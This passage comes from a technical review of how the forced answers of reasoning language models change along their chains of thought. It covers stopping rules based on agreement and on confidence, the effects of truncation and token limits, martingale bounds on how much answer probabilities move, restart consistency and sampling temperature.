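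Mo and colleagues take this as support for their view that many early forced answers are placeholders. If the model had settled on a wrong answer, they argue, both requests should have produced it. The late results limit how far this argument goes. Most late answers stay the same when the wording changes, so the wording can't be what makes them stable. (The text often contains the answer by then, and both requests can simply lead the model to copy it.)

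The 54% also doesn't directly test the claim about repeated answers, because it covers all early prefixes, including those where the forced answer was changing from one cut to the next. A direct test would take only prefixes where the last three answers agreed and check whether the other wording gives the same answer. The existing data would be enough for this.

A near-tie could also make answers sensitive to wording, even if the wording has almost no effect on the probabilities. With random sampling, answers to two wordings can differ even if the wording has no effect on the probabilities. If one answer has a probability of 68% and the rest is spread thinly over many others, two random draws differ about 54% of the time.

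Repeated sampling would separate these explanations. At one prefix, an experimenter could sample 100 forced answers under each wording. Let *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ be the probabilities of answer *i* under the two wordings. Then

- two answers to the same wording differ with probability 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ² (or 1 − Σ*q*ᵢ² for the other wording);
- two answers to different wordings differ with probability 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ.

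Disagreement between wordings exceeds the average disagreement within them by ½Σ(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)², which is zero only if both wordings produce the same distribution. Three invented cases show what to expect:

| Case | Split under wording 1 | Split under wording 2 | Disagreement within a wording | Disagreement between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 51/49 | 49/51 | 50% | 50% |
| Answer produced by the request | 95/5 | 5/95 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
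| Settled answer | 99/1 | 99/1 | 2% | 2% |

Greedy decoding couldn't distinguish the near-tie from the case where the request produces the answer, because the two wordings would get different answers in both cases.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study the wording of questions. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks in seven equivalent wordings, with five samples for each. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than answers to the same wording. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. Wording had an effect, but more than a third of the disagreement would have appeared without rewording. *Brittlebench* (2026) notes that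 a test without repeated runs can only give an upper limit on the effect of wording. The 54% early in the trace is also only an upper limit if the forced answers involved any randomness.

Some evidence suggests that near-ties between possible answers matter here. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) studied medical models that answer questions about images, and measured how widely each model's probability was spread over the possible answers. When a question whose answer changed under rewording was paired with one whose answer didn't, the spread was wider for the changed one about 82% of the time. These models weren't answering from truncated reasoning, but the same could easily be true of early prefixes.

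An early forced answer can also be a reasonable guess. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) forced answers to forecasting questions before any reasoning and found probability spread over several candidates. On 67% of the questions, the forced answer matched the model's most frequent answer after reasoning, so reasoning concentrated the probability on the candidate that was already leading. A placeholder such as 0 can be as stable as a good first guess, so the answer trajectory alone doesn't show which one the model has given.

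### Wrong answers labelled by hand

Mo and colleagues also had two annotators examine all 134 cases in an exploratory run where the forced answers agreed on a wrong value. The annotators judged that the model had not converged in 56.7% of the cases, where the forced answers included intermediate results, placeholders and guesses made before any final candidate had appeared. Another 18.7% were format artefacts, such as an option letter for a question without options. Only 24.6% were wrong answers that the model had settled on.

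These shares describe only wrong answers, so they don't show how often agreed answers in general are placeholders. In the larger test, about half of the first agreed answers were correct, and some of those may also have been lucky guesses. The exploratory run used a single model and problem set and limited each trace to 3,072 tokens. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their short agreement window makes unconverged answers especially common. The 95% interval for the largest group's share of the 134 cases is about 48% to 65%, so that group may not be a majority.

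### A search through 3,520 stopping rules

If three agreeing answers are too few, an obvious remedy is to require more. Mo and colleagues tried this on 3,420 traces, forcing an answer every 128 tokens:

| Agreeing answers required | Completed traces stopped early | Stops on an answer the model later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,167 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 3,037 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
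| 12 | 2,045 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 887 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 611 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Twelve agreeing answers span about 1,400 tokens, yet the model later abandoned one such answer in nine. In 155 of these 216 cases, stopping early gave a wrong answer that the remaining reasoning would have corrected. In another 45, it exchanged one wrong answer for another, and in 16 it kept a correct answer that the model would have lost. Some imbalance is inevitable because most traces end correctly, which leaves more answers that stopping early can make worse than it can improve.

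The share of abandoned answers levels off at about 7%, which Mo and colleagues take as a sign that requiring more agreement can't eliminate the problem. But each row of the table covers a different set of traces. Thirty answers at this spacing take at least 3,700 tokens, so only long traces can meet that requirement, and long traces tend to come from harder problems. Part of that 7% may therefore reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than a fixed limit of using agreement as the test.

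Mo and colleagues then widened the search to 3,520 rules by varying the number of answers compared, the share that had to agree, the spacing of the cuts and several other settings. They set three standards in advance. The strictest allowed accuracy to fall by at most 1 percentage point and required a saving of at least 10% of the tokens, while the loosest allowed a fall of up to 3.5 points but required a saving of at least 30%. Each standard also required savings in most of the 18 combinations. They call the search preregistered, meaning that they fixed the plan beforehand in their own repository rather than depositing it with an outside registry.

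None of the rules met any of the standards on the problems reserved for choosing a rule. Only 40 rules kept the accuracy loss within 1 point, and the best of those saved 0.2% of the tokens.

DEER, an existing method, met all three standards on the same traces. It forces a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning and stops if the model's confidence in that answer exceeds a threshold. At the strictest standard, it saved 28.2% of the tokens and lost 0.33 points of accuracy. Part of its advantage came from where it forced the answers. When Mo and colleagues measured confidence at the same positions as the agreement rules, the largest saving with at most a 1-point loss in accuracy was 13.9%.

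Confidence helps because a greedy answer with a probability of 40% can repeat just as steadily as one with 99%.

The failure of all 3,520 rules is less conclusive than it sounds because it depends partly on how Mo and colleagues averaged their results. They gave the 18 combinations equal weight, although those with AIME problems had only six each. One extra wrong answer in such a combination lowers the overall accuracy by 1/6 ÷ 18, or 0.93 points, which is nearly the full 1-point loss allowed by the strictest standard. When they weighted every problem equally, 634 rules stayed within that limit, and the best of them saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%.

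The small samples also make the result sensitive to the choice of problems. Of the 478 rules that met the strictest standard on the training problems, none met it on the problems reserved for choosing a rule, but 364 met it on the final test problems. The evidence that no agreement rule can work is therefore weaker than the evidence that agreement is a worse stopping signal than confidence.

Agreement may still be useful alongside other evidence. PUMA, the method proposed in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, checks the forced answer only after the reasoning steps become repetitive. It reduced token use by 26.2% on average while preserving accuracy.

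### Many answers from one line of reasoning

Agreement among answers from one trace is weak evidence partly because the prefixes overlap. Suppose a model working on the train question misreads the departure time as 14:15 in its first sentence. It calculates a journey of 170 minutes, subtracts the stop and gets 150. If the model never corrects the mistake, twenty forced answers of 150 all depend on the same misreading.

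Suppose that 30% of traces make this mistake and that all later forced answers in those traces repeat it. Twenty agreeing answers from one trace then still have a 30% chance of being wrong. If the experimenter instead samples three separate traces, all three are wrong with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, and all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. When the three agree, their answer is therefore wrong 2.7/(2.7 + 34.3), or 7.3%, of the time. With five agreeing traces, the figure is 1.4%.

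Real traces are less independent than the calculation assumes. Scalena and colleagues found the same wrong guesses in separate traces of the same problem, so three agreeing traces would usually provide less protection than calculated.

The shared history matters less if the question is whether this particular trace has settled, because answers from other traces can't show that. But agreement among the forced answers reflects only the text so far, and a later sentence may still correct that text. Mo and colleagues didn't experimentally vary the dependence between forced answers, so they can't say how much of the failure comes from shared history and how much from placeholders.

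### Reasoning that continues after the cut

*VERS* (2026) compared three ways to proceed once an answer seems to have settled. The small model Qwen3-1.7B reasoned about 387 questions, nearly all school maths problems, until four consecutive forced answers agreed, which typically took about 540 tokens. From exactly the same text, the model then returned the agreed answer, ended its thinking section and wrote an answer, or continued to reason.

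| What happened after four agreeing answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Return the agreed answer | 39.5% |
| End the thinking section and write an answer | 49.4% |
| Continue reasoning | 53.2% |

Letting the model write its answer freely closes more than two-thirds of the gap between returning the answer and continuing to reason. It raises accuracy by about 10 percentage points, even though the reasoning stops at the same point. The two wordings that Mo and colleagues compared differed by less than 1 point in accuracy, but both allowed only 32 tokens for the answer. Room to write seems to matter more for accuracy than wording does, presumably because a model with enough room can do the missing calculation in its answer.

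Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models often do this. They stopped four reasoning models early by inserting the marker that normally ends the thinking section. Sometimes the model carried on reasoning in what was supposed to be its answer, then wrote a second end marker and only then gave the answer. Koh and colleagues call this spurious termination. Its average frequency across five sets of questions depended heavily on the model and on which of two methods chose the stopping point:

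| Model | Stopped by confidence (DEER) | Stopped by agreement (DynaSoR) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

On MATH-500, R1-Distill-14B never wrote a second marker when it ended its thinking by itself, but it wrote one in about 40% of cases when the cut removed 90 to 100% of the reasoning. Across all five sets of questions, the text before the second marker was longer when the cut had removed more reasoning, and words such as "Wait" appeared almost only in that text. The model seems to have made up for some of the lost reasoning.

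The second marker is only a sign that the model is still reasoning in its answer. When Koh and colleagues prevented the model from writing it, the average answer grew from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.4%. A model can also reason in its answer without writing another marker, so the low rates of second markers in the table don't prove that the reasoning stopped. Adding a phrase before the inserted marker to introduce the answer worked much better. It reduced the rate of second markers from 16.3% to 0.1% and raised accuracy slightly, to 74.6%.

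Limiting forced answers to a single option letter largely avoids this problem because the model has no room to continue reasoning. In a free-form reply, the model can work out the decisive step, so its answer may appear to switch too early, at a prefix that didn't yet contain that step.

The answer without reasoning, which is the starting point of a trajectory, can have the same problem. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models sometimes still wrote reasoning before answering when their thinking mode was turned off, especially on open-ended questions and least often on yes/no questions. Comparisons between reasoning and no reasoning may therefore compare more reasoning with less.

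### When a token limit removes the answer

Partial reasoning sometimes appears to be worse than none. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) limited models to a percentage of the tokens they normally used. At a 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems when it reasoned and 53% when told to answer directly. Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads the model, for example by leaving it with premises but no conclusion.

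That may happen, and Dalton's addition problems showed a similar drop in the middle of a trace. But Su and colleagues limited the length of the whole response instead of forcing an answer at the cut. A model that reached the limit while still reasoning may have given no answer, which they would have counted as a failure. The 17% could therefore contain many missing answers and few misleading ones.

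The comparison with direct answers is also unclear. The percentages match a set of 30 problems, so they seem to represent 5 and 16 correct answers. The problems came from AIME, where every answer is a whole number with at most three digits. Direct answers were limited to half their normal length, which would often have cut off part of the number if the model had written nothing else. So the direct responses probably contained other text, which may have included some working.

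Grok 4.1 was an exception. With reasoning, it still solved 83% of the problems when limited to 10% of its usual tokens. It may cope better with short reasoning, or the limit may not have restricted all of its reasoning. Forcing an answer from each truncated trace and reporting missing answers separately would show whether the partial reasoning itself does any harm.

Missing answers can also make reasoning look better than it is. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) repeatedly asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model usually recommended walking. With thinking switched on and a limit of 1,024 tokens, it recommended walking in 45 to 95% of responses, depending on the instructions. This suggested that thinking helped prevent the mistake.

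When Jo read the responses, he found 35 that contained no recommendation, and in 31 of those the token limit had cut the model off while it was thinking. He had counted them as responses without the wrong answer. After he raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, no response was cut off, the model recommended walking in 85 to 100% of responses, and the apparent benefit of thinking disappeared.

The results of Mo and colleagues also depend on how unfinished traces are counted. At a threshold of twelve agreeing answers, they found that 155 stops lost a correct answer and 16 saved one, leaving out traces that hadn't finished within the token limit. Counting those traces as wrong raised the number of saved answers to 57. At a threshold of thirty, counting them as wrong reversed the balance, with 30 correct answers lost and 39 saved.

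### Whether relevant text is needed to move the answer

When a model switches its answer after more reasoning, the content of that reasoning may not be the cause. Longer text of any kind could shift the probabilities, as could text that merely resembles reasoning. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, using five models and two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length and measured the probability of each option letter. Then they replaced the truncated trace with other text of the same length and measured again.

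| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy compared with no reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Its full original trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The original tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Only the original trace produced large gains, so length and style can't explain why forced answers improve. The shuffled trace helped a little, perhaps because it still contained important terms or several mentions of the correct option.

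Irrelevant text can also change a forced answer. Accuracy fell by 18.4 points when the model was given reasoning about a different question, so it must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one on at least 18.4% of the questions. It may have copied an option letter from the other question's reasoning.

Formatting also caused false switches. In 27% of its traces, Qwen3-8B used the box that normally surrounds a final maths answer, which made it more likely to answer "A" when forced to choose a letter. Its accuracy fell between the 90% cut and the full trace, while the other models improved. Many of these cases would appear in an answer trajectory as late changes.

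Ballon and colleagues also ended the reasoning in two ways, either with the end marker alone or with a sentence about the user's limited time before the marker. The average curves were similar, but individual answers may still have differed. For example, the two requests used by Mo and colleagues had almost the same overall accuracy but produced different answers at more than half of the early prefixes.

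The replacement texts could also provide a baseline for counting switches. Ballon and colleagues report how often the most probable answer changes from one tenth of the original trace to the next, and they could calculate the same rate for random tokens and for reasoning about a different question. If irrelevant text changes the answer nearly as often on the same questions, most switches probably come from near-ties or from the model's response to any added text. If the original trace causes many more switches, its content must be responsible for the difference.

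## Restarting the same reasoning from the same point

Replacing or scrambling the text of a trace shows only what a forced answer depends on. To learn whether the model would have finished with a different answer, an experimenter can compare the forced answer with several free continuations from the same prefix. Zhou and colleagues did this at 379 prefixes where the forced answer was correct. Their mathematics also helps show how much stability and change to expect from any model that samples text at random.

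### Two probabilities at one prefix

Let *f* be the probability that the forced answer at a prefix is correct, and *q* the probability that a free continuation from the same prefix ends correctly. Zhou and colleagues call *f* the commitment and *q* the verdict. Two prefixes with the same *q* can have very different values of *f*. If *q* is 50% at both, but *f* is 75% at the first and 25% at the second, stopping the model raises accuracy by 25 points at the first and lowers it by 25 at the second.

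The difference *f* − *q* equals the amount by which *f* can be expected to fall during the rest of the trace. This is because *f* and *q* are equal at the end of the trace, where the forced answer is the final answer, and *q* is a martingale, so its expected change until then is zero. In the train example, after "That makes 135 minutes", the forced answer is wrong and 90% of the continuations are right. So *f* is 0, *q* is 0.9, and *f* can be expected to rise by 90 percentage points even though the likely outcome is already clear.

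The false correction described earlier created a large gap in the same direction, since it changed most forced answers but hardly any outcomes. In a second test, at 96 prefixes that included the 90 from the first, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the current answer was incorrect and the solution would be redone, without naming another answer. After this sentence, 91.7% of forced answers stayed correct, whereas the false correction, which also gave a wrong number, had changed 68%. This suggests that most of those changes came from the wrong number rather than the doubt.

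### How often the model loses a correct answer

For the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens for each problem in MATH-500, and the researchers forced a greedy answer every 512 tokens. They took every trace with a correct forced answer in the first 2,048 tokens and cut it at the first such answer. They did this regardless of how the trace ended, so the selection didn't favour traces that later lost the correct answer. From each prefix they sampled four continuations at temperature 0.6, each limited to the number of tokens the original trace had left.

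The continuations were correct 96.4% of the time, an average loss of 3.6 points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). If every continuation had carried the same 3.6% risk, the losses would have been spread much more evenly than they were:

| Continuations that lost the answer | Prefixes expected at a uniform 3.6% risk | Prefixes observed |
|---|---|---|
| None of 4 | 327 | 348 |
| 1 of 4 | 49 | 18 |
| 2 or 3 of 4 | 3 | 10 |
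| All 4 | less than 0.001 | 3 |

So the answer is much less secure at some prefixes than at others. But a correct forced answer doesn't prove that the model had worked anything out, and the 12 prefixes whose original traces ended wrong show why this matters. In one test, Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 forced answers at each of these prefixes. In a later one, they sampled eight continuations. Combining the two sets of results gives:

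| Problem | Cut at token | Forced answers correct | Continuations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 381 | 512 | 9 of 16 | 0 of 8 |
| 128 | 512 | 13 of 16 | 0 of 8 |
| 9 | 2,048 | 6 of 16 | 1 of 8 |
| 326 | 2,048 | 16 of 16 | 1 of 8 |
| 126 | 1,024 | 10 of 16 | 2 of 8 |
| 382 | 2,048 | 6 of 16 | 2 of 8 |
| 398 | 512 | 15 of 16 | 6 of 8 |
| 101 | 1,536 | 16 of 16 | 6 of 8 |
| 120 | 1,536 | 16 of 16 | 7 of 8 |
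| 238 | 1,536 | 15 of 16 | 7 of 8 |
| 274 | 2,048 | 15 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| 493 | 1,536 | 16 of 16 | 8 of 8 |

On the last six problems, the forced answer was almost always right and so were most continuations, so the original traces ended wrong mainly by chance. On five of the first six, the forced answer was itself uncertain, and the greedy answer happened to be the right one among several candidates. Problem 326 is the only one where continued reasoning seems to reliably lead the model away from a correct answer it would otherwise give every time.

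Twelve prefixes are too few to establish a gap between two modes, even though none of them had three, four or five correct continuations. Similar gaps also tend to appear in any process whose outcome gradually becomes certain.

The token limit also affects what counts as a loss. From these 12 prefixes, 85 of the 96 continuations ran out of tokens, so the researchers had to force the "final" answer as well. From 12 comparable prefixes whose traces had ended correctly, 28 of 96 ran out. Many of the recorded losses are therefore forced answers from unfinished reasoning, and the model might have recovered with more tokens. In a separate set of traces, raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens reduced the share that ran out from 44% to 11%, but the share that lost an early correct answer was 2.5% with the shorter limit and 3.3% with the longer one.

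Forced answers change much more often than outcomes do. Among the original traces for 367 of the harder problems, 40 had a correct forced answer followed by a wrong one. Only 13 traces that had a correct forced answer at any point ended with a wrong answer.

Stopping early can therefore improve accuracy only slightly. Zhou and colleagues calculated the effect of a rule that knows the correct answer and stops each trace as soon as the model gives it. On 110 test traces, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1%, a difference of two traces. The same rule would have saved 39% of the tokens, which is the practical reason to stop early.

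### Whether every problem carries the same risk

Zhou and colleagues sampled eight new traces for each of the 367 problems to separate luck from differences between problems. Of these 2,936 traces, 100 (3.4%) had an early correct answer but ended wrong. Another 249 had no correct forced answer in the first 2,048 tokens but ended right.

If every trace had the same 3.4% risk, the number of losses among the eight traces of a problem would follow a binomial distribution with a variance of 8 × 0.034 × 0.966, or 0.26. The observed variance was 2.6 times as large. Under the same assumption, the chance of five or more losses in eight traces is about 0.0000024, so the expected number of such problems among 367 is about 0.001, but there were five.

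Uniform noise can't produce this pattern, but many other explanations can. The next table compares the results with two hypothetical ones whose mean and variance nearly match the data's. In one, nine problems have a 57% risk and all the others have 2%. In the other, risk varies continuously, following a beta distribution with most problems near zero and progressively fewer at higher values.

| | One common risk | Two groups | Continuous range | Observed |
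|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one loss | 89 | 62 | 52 | 57 |
| Problems with five or more losses | 0.001 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Both fit reasonably well. The test shows that problems differ, but not whether they fall into groups. Even a clear division into two groups wouldn't establish two answering modes, since a few problems might have a tempting wrong answer.

Difficulty has no simple relation to these losses, because a model can lose only a correct answer that it has already reached. The same model lost an early correct answer in 3.8% of traces on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems where its final accuracy was 48.8%. On AIME 2024 it lost none in 120 traces, but only 12 of those traces ever had an early correct answer. The concentration of losses stayed about the same when the researchers left out problems on which the model never gave an early correct answer,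 so it isn't just a result of including problems where the model had no such answer to lose.

The same problem can also produce both kinds of trace. On the ten problems whose original trace had lost a correct answer, 23.8% of the new traces also lost one, compared with 2.1% on problems whose original trace had kept one. The difference is large, but most of the new traces on those ten problems didn't repeat the loss. If there are two answering modes, the question alone doesn't determine which one the model uses.

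### Why average accuracy falls as traces get longer

As mentioned earlier, the average accuracy of forced answers can fall with length simply because easier problems finish first. Suppose four traces are running, three with a correct forced answer and one with a wrong one, so accuracy is 75%. Two of the correct traces then finish. Accuracy among the remaining two is 50%, although no answer has changed. This is a survivorship effect, and Zhou and colleagues show that it separates exactly from real changes of answer. Any change in the curve is the sum of

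- the change in accuracy among traces that are still running at the later point, measured on the same traces at both points;
- the difference at the earlier point between the accuracy of those traces and that of all traces then running.

They applied this to six models on MATH-500, adding up the changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens:

| Model | Change in the curve (points) | From changed answers | From traces finishing |
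|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

Answers in unfinished traces improved in all six models, and where the curve fell, it fell because finished traces dropped out. The evidence is weaker for very long traces. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's curve fell by 28.6 points between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. Changed answers contributed +7.9 points, but the 95% interval for that contribution includes zero, running from −4.4 to +21.8.

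The same effect could make answer switching seem to increase with length in a plot, even if every trace switched less often as it went on. Following a fixed set of traces, or comparing positions only within the same trace, avoids this problem.

### How much movement probability theory requires

The martingale property applies to any answer, right or wrong. Let *q* now be the probability that a free continuation ends in one particular answer, such as 115 in the train example. Let *p* be the value of *q* before any reasoning. When the trace ends, *q* is 1 if the model gave that answer and 0 if it didn't. These facts determine how much *q* moves on average.

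At each step *q* changes by some amount *d*, which averages zero. The average of (*q* + *d*)² is therefore *q*² plus the average of *d*², so every step raises the expected value of *q*² by the expected squared change. At the end *q* is either 0 or 1, so *q*² equals *q*, whose average is still *p*. The expected value of *q*² has gone from *p*² to *p*, which means that

expected sum of squared changes = *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

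Zhou and colleagues use the same step-by-step calculation in one of their proofs. If *q* starts at 0.7, its squared changes add up to 0.21 on average, however the model reasons. If *q* moves in a single jump, it rises by 0.3 in 70% of traces and falls by 0.7 in the other 30%, which gives 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the reasoning has a hundred equally important steps, the total is still 0.21, and *q* typically changes by about 4.6 percentage points at each step.

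An answer that starts at 99% has an expected total of 0.0099, while one that starts at 50% has 0.25, about 25 times as much. Some questions will therefore look stable and others changeable simply because their answers start at different probabilities.

The same formula applies from any point in the trace, so the remaining movement is *q*(1 − *q*). This shrinks as *q* approaches 0 or 1, so late stability is automatic. For example, a program that flips a coin nine times and answers "yes" if at least five flips are heads does the same thing at every step. Even so, its answer is certain before the last two flips in 45% of runs, and before the last one in 73%.

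Some reversals are also inevitable. If an answer has a 90% probability at some prefix, the model must end with a different answer in 10% of continuations. If there is one rival at 10% and *q* moves in very small steps, the rival reaches 50% in 20% of continuations, and the model still ends with the original answer in half of those. If *q* moves in a single jump instead, the rival takes the lead in 10% of continuations and keeps it. Temporary reversals in the most frequent answer among free continuations are therefore a sign of gradual movement, unless sampling noise caused them.

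### Looking for concentrated movement

Since the expected total squared change is fixed, evidence for distinct modes has to come from how that change is distributed across steps. The answer settles at a single step if that step accounts for nearly all the squared change in its trace, and changes gradually if many steps contribute.

Sampling noise can easily hide the difference. With 16 continuations per prefix, an estimate of a 70% probability has a variance of 0.21/16, or about 0.013, and the difference between two such estimates has twice that variance. Over 20 steps in which the true probability stays the same, noise adds about 0.53 to the sum of squared changes, two and a half times the 0.21 that real changes contribute over the whole trace. With 200 continuations per prefix, noise adds about 0.04.

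An experimenter can either subtract the expected noise or split the continuations at each prefix into two halves. Each half gives a separate estimate of every change, and the product of the two estimates averages to the true squared change because their errors are independent. Noise has usually inflated the largest estimated change, so the experimenter should use one half to pick the step with the largest change and the other to measure that change.

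*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* divided traces into 20 chunks and sampled 128 continuations after each one to find which parts of a trace help the model succeed. On AIME 2024, between 36% and 62% of correct traces, depending on the model, contained a chunk that raised the chance of success by at least 40 percentage points. That is more than six standard errors, so it can't be sampling noise. A 40-point change adds 0.16 to the sum of squared changes, which is the whole expected total for an answer that starts with a 20% probability.

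Many traces on these hard problems show clearly concentrated movement. On the easier problems of MATH-500, only 19% to 30% of correct traces had such a rise, perhaps because many started too high for one. Large rises don't require two modes, since the model may have written a decisive piece of text, as at the change points discussed earlier.

The paper also reports that 5% to 41% of correct traces on AIME 2024 had a drop of at least 30 percentage points in the chance of success. It calls it surprising that so much text made success less likely, and describes the drops as going against its proof that the chance of success rises on average along traces that end correctly. But an average can rise while individual traces fall. If the chance of success starts at 50% and moves in very small steps, a quarter of the traces that end correctly will at some point drop to 20%. Many of the reported drops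 could therefore occur in ordinary reasoning, without any special tendency to go astray.

### When the rule doesn't apply

The formula holds only when the original trace and its continuations come from the same model, prompt and sampling settings. A greedy trace breaks this condition. Suppose the next token is "so" with probability 60%, after which *q* is 0.9, or "but" with probability 40%, after which *q* is 0.4. Before the token, *q* is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. In a sampled trace, *q* rises to 0.9 or falls to 0.4, and averages 0.7. A greedy trace always takes "so", and *q* always rises to 0.9. Because this movement is predictable, the squared changes in *q* needn't add up to *p*(1 − *p*).

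Both studies by Bigelow and colleagues follow greedy traces, but they also include continuations from the other plausible tokens. These are enough to calculate the average squared change a sampled trace would make at each position. In the example, this average is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06.

Changing the prompt also breaks the rule. In *Thought Branches*, the misleading hint was in the question when the model wrote its traces but not when it continued them. Text written under the hint can keep shifting those continuations in one direction, so *q* can climb steadily in a way it couldn't if the prompt had stayed the same. The smooth rise reported in the paper is real, but it may not be typical of how answers form when the question doesn't change.

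Choosing traces by their outcome has a similar effect. If *q* is 50% and the next sentence will take it to 80% or 20% with equal probability, the average afterwards is still 50%. But among traces that eventually give the answer, 80% went through the higher value, so their average is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. The probability of a trace's own final answer therefore rises on average, even when the average over all traces stays the same.

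Cutting traces at a percentage of their length causes a smaller problem. A trace's length isn't known until it ends, so the position of the cut contains information about the part that comes after it. Cutting at fixed token counts or at the ends of sentences avoids this.

### Correct and wrong answers after a restart

If a model restarts from a late prefix, how often does it give the same answer again? *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* tested this with five reasoning models on four sets of maths and science problems. For each trace, the researchers kept the first 75% of the tokens and sampled one continuation. They averaged the results over problems on which the model had given both correct and wrong answers. Correct answers returned more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set, though the gap varied widely:

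| Model and problems | Correct answers that returned | Wrong answers that returned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Nemotron3-30B, Brumo 2025 | 75.6% | 15.3% |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% |

On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of expert-written science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reached a different answer in 78% of restarts from wrong traces, even though the restarts kept three-quarters of the original text. Most of those wrong answers can't have settled early. But the averages leave out problems where the traces were all right or all wrong, and those would include many of the most stable answers.

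It is tempting to conclude that correct reasoning holds its answer more firmly. The martingale result suggests a simpler explanation. A restart from an empty prefix is just a new trace, so it returns any given answer with probability *p*, the answer's overall frequency. A restart from the very end returns it with certainty. In between, if the cut is at a fixed token count, the return rate is

*p* + *s*(1 − *p*),

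where *s* is the share of the expected total *p*(1 − *p*) that the traces have used up by the cut. The reason is that traces ending in an answer come disproportionately from prefixes where that answer was already likely.

With only two possible answers, *s* is the same for both, so the more common answer always returns more often. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30% and the wrong one 70%, and half of the movement has happened by the cut. The correct answer then returns 65% of the time and the wrong one 85%. With many possible wrong answers, each may be rare even if the model is usually wrong, so the correct answer can return more often than any of them.

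This fits the paper's finding that correct answers return more often when the model is more accurate on the problem, while the return rate of wrong answers depends much less on accuracy. It also fits the finding that correct answers return more often than wrong ones even on problems the model usually gets wrong, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. The formula is only approximate here because the cuts are at a percentage of each trace's length, so some of the gap may have another cause. The researchers sampled 128 traces per problem for most models, so they could calculate how often two separate traces of the same problem agree, for both correct and wrong answers, and check whether the 75% prefix raises agreement more for one than for the other.

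*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* seems to disagree, since it reports that correct answers are not necessarily more stable than wrong ones. Its stability measure estimates the same quantity as the return rate, but for individual traces at many cuts instead of as an average over problems at one cut. Its examples come from two AIME questions, answered by Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, where correct and wrong traces had similar curves. The paper gives no overall average for stability, so these examples show that stable wrong answers exist but not how common they are.

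The return rates allow for many such cases. On AIME 2025, more than 60% of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers came back after a restart. The formula predicts that when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one on a given problem, the wrong answer will usually be more stable too.

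## Repeated runs, temperature and numerical error

Sampling temperature affects how often an answer comes back after a restart and how many times the answer switches within a trajectory. Lowering the temperature reduces sampling noise, but much more for some questions than for others. Even at temperature zero, two runs of the same model on the same text can give different answers.

### What a lower temperature removes

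The effect of temperature is easy to calculate when the answer is a single token. The program divides every token's score by the temperature *T* before converting the scores into probabilities, which raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1/*T*. A 60/40 split has odds of 1.5. At *T* = 0.6, the odds become 1.5^(1/0.6), or 1.97, and the split becomes about 66/34.

| Split at *T* = 1 | At *T* = 0.6 | At *T* = 0.2 | Greedy decoding |
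|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 52/48 | 55/45 | 100/0 |
| 60/40 | 66/34 | 88/12 | 100/0 |
| 90/10 | 97.5/2.5 | over 99.99/0.01 | 100/0 |

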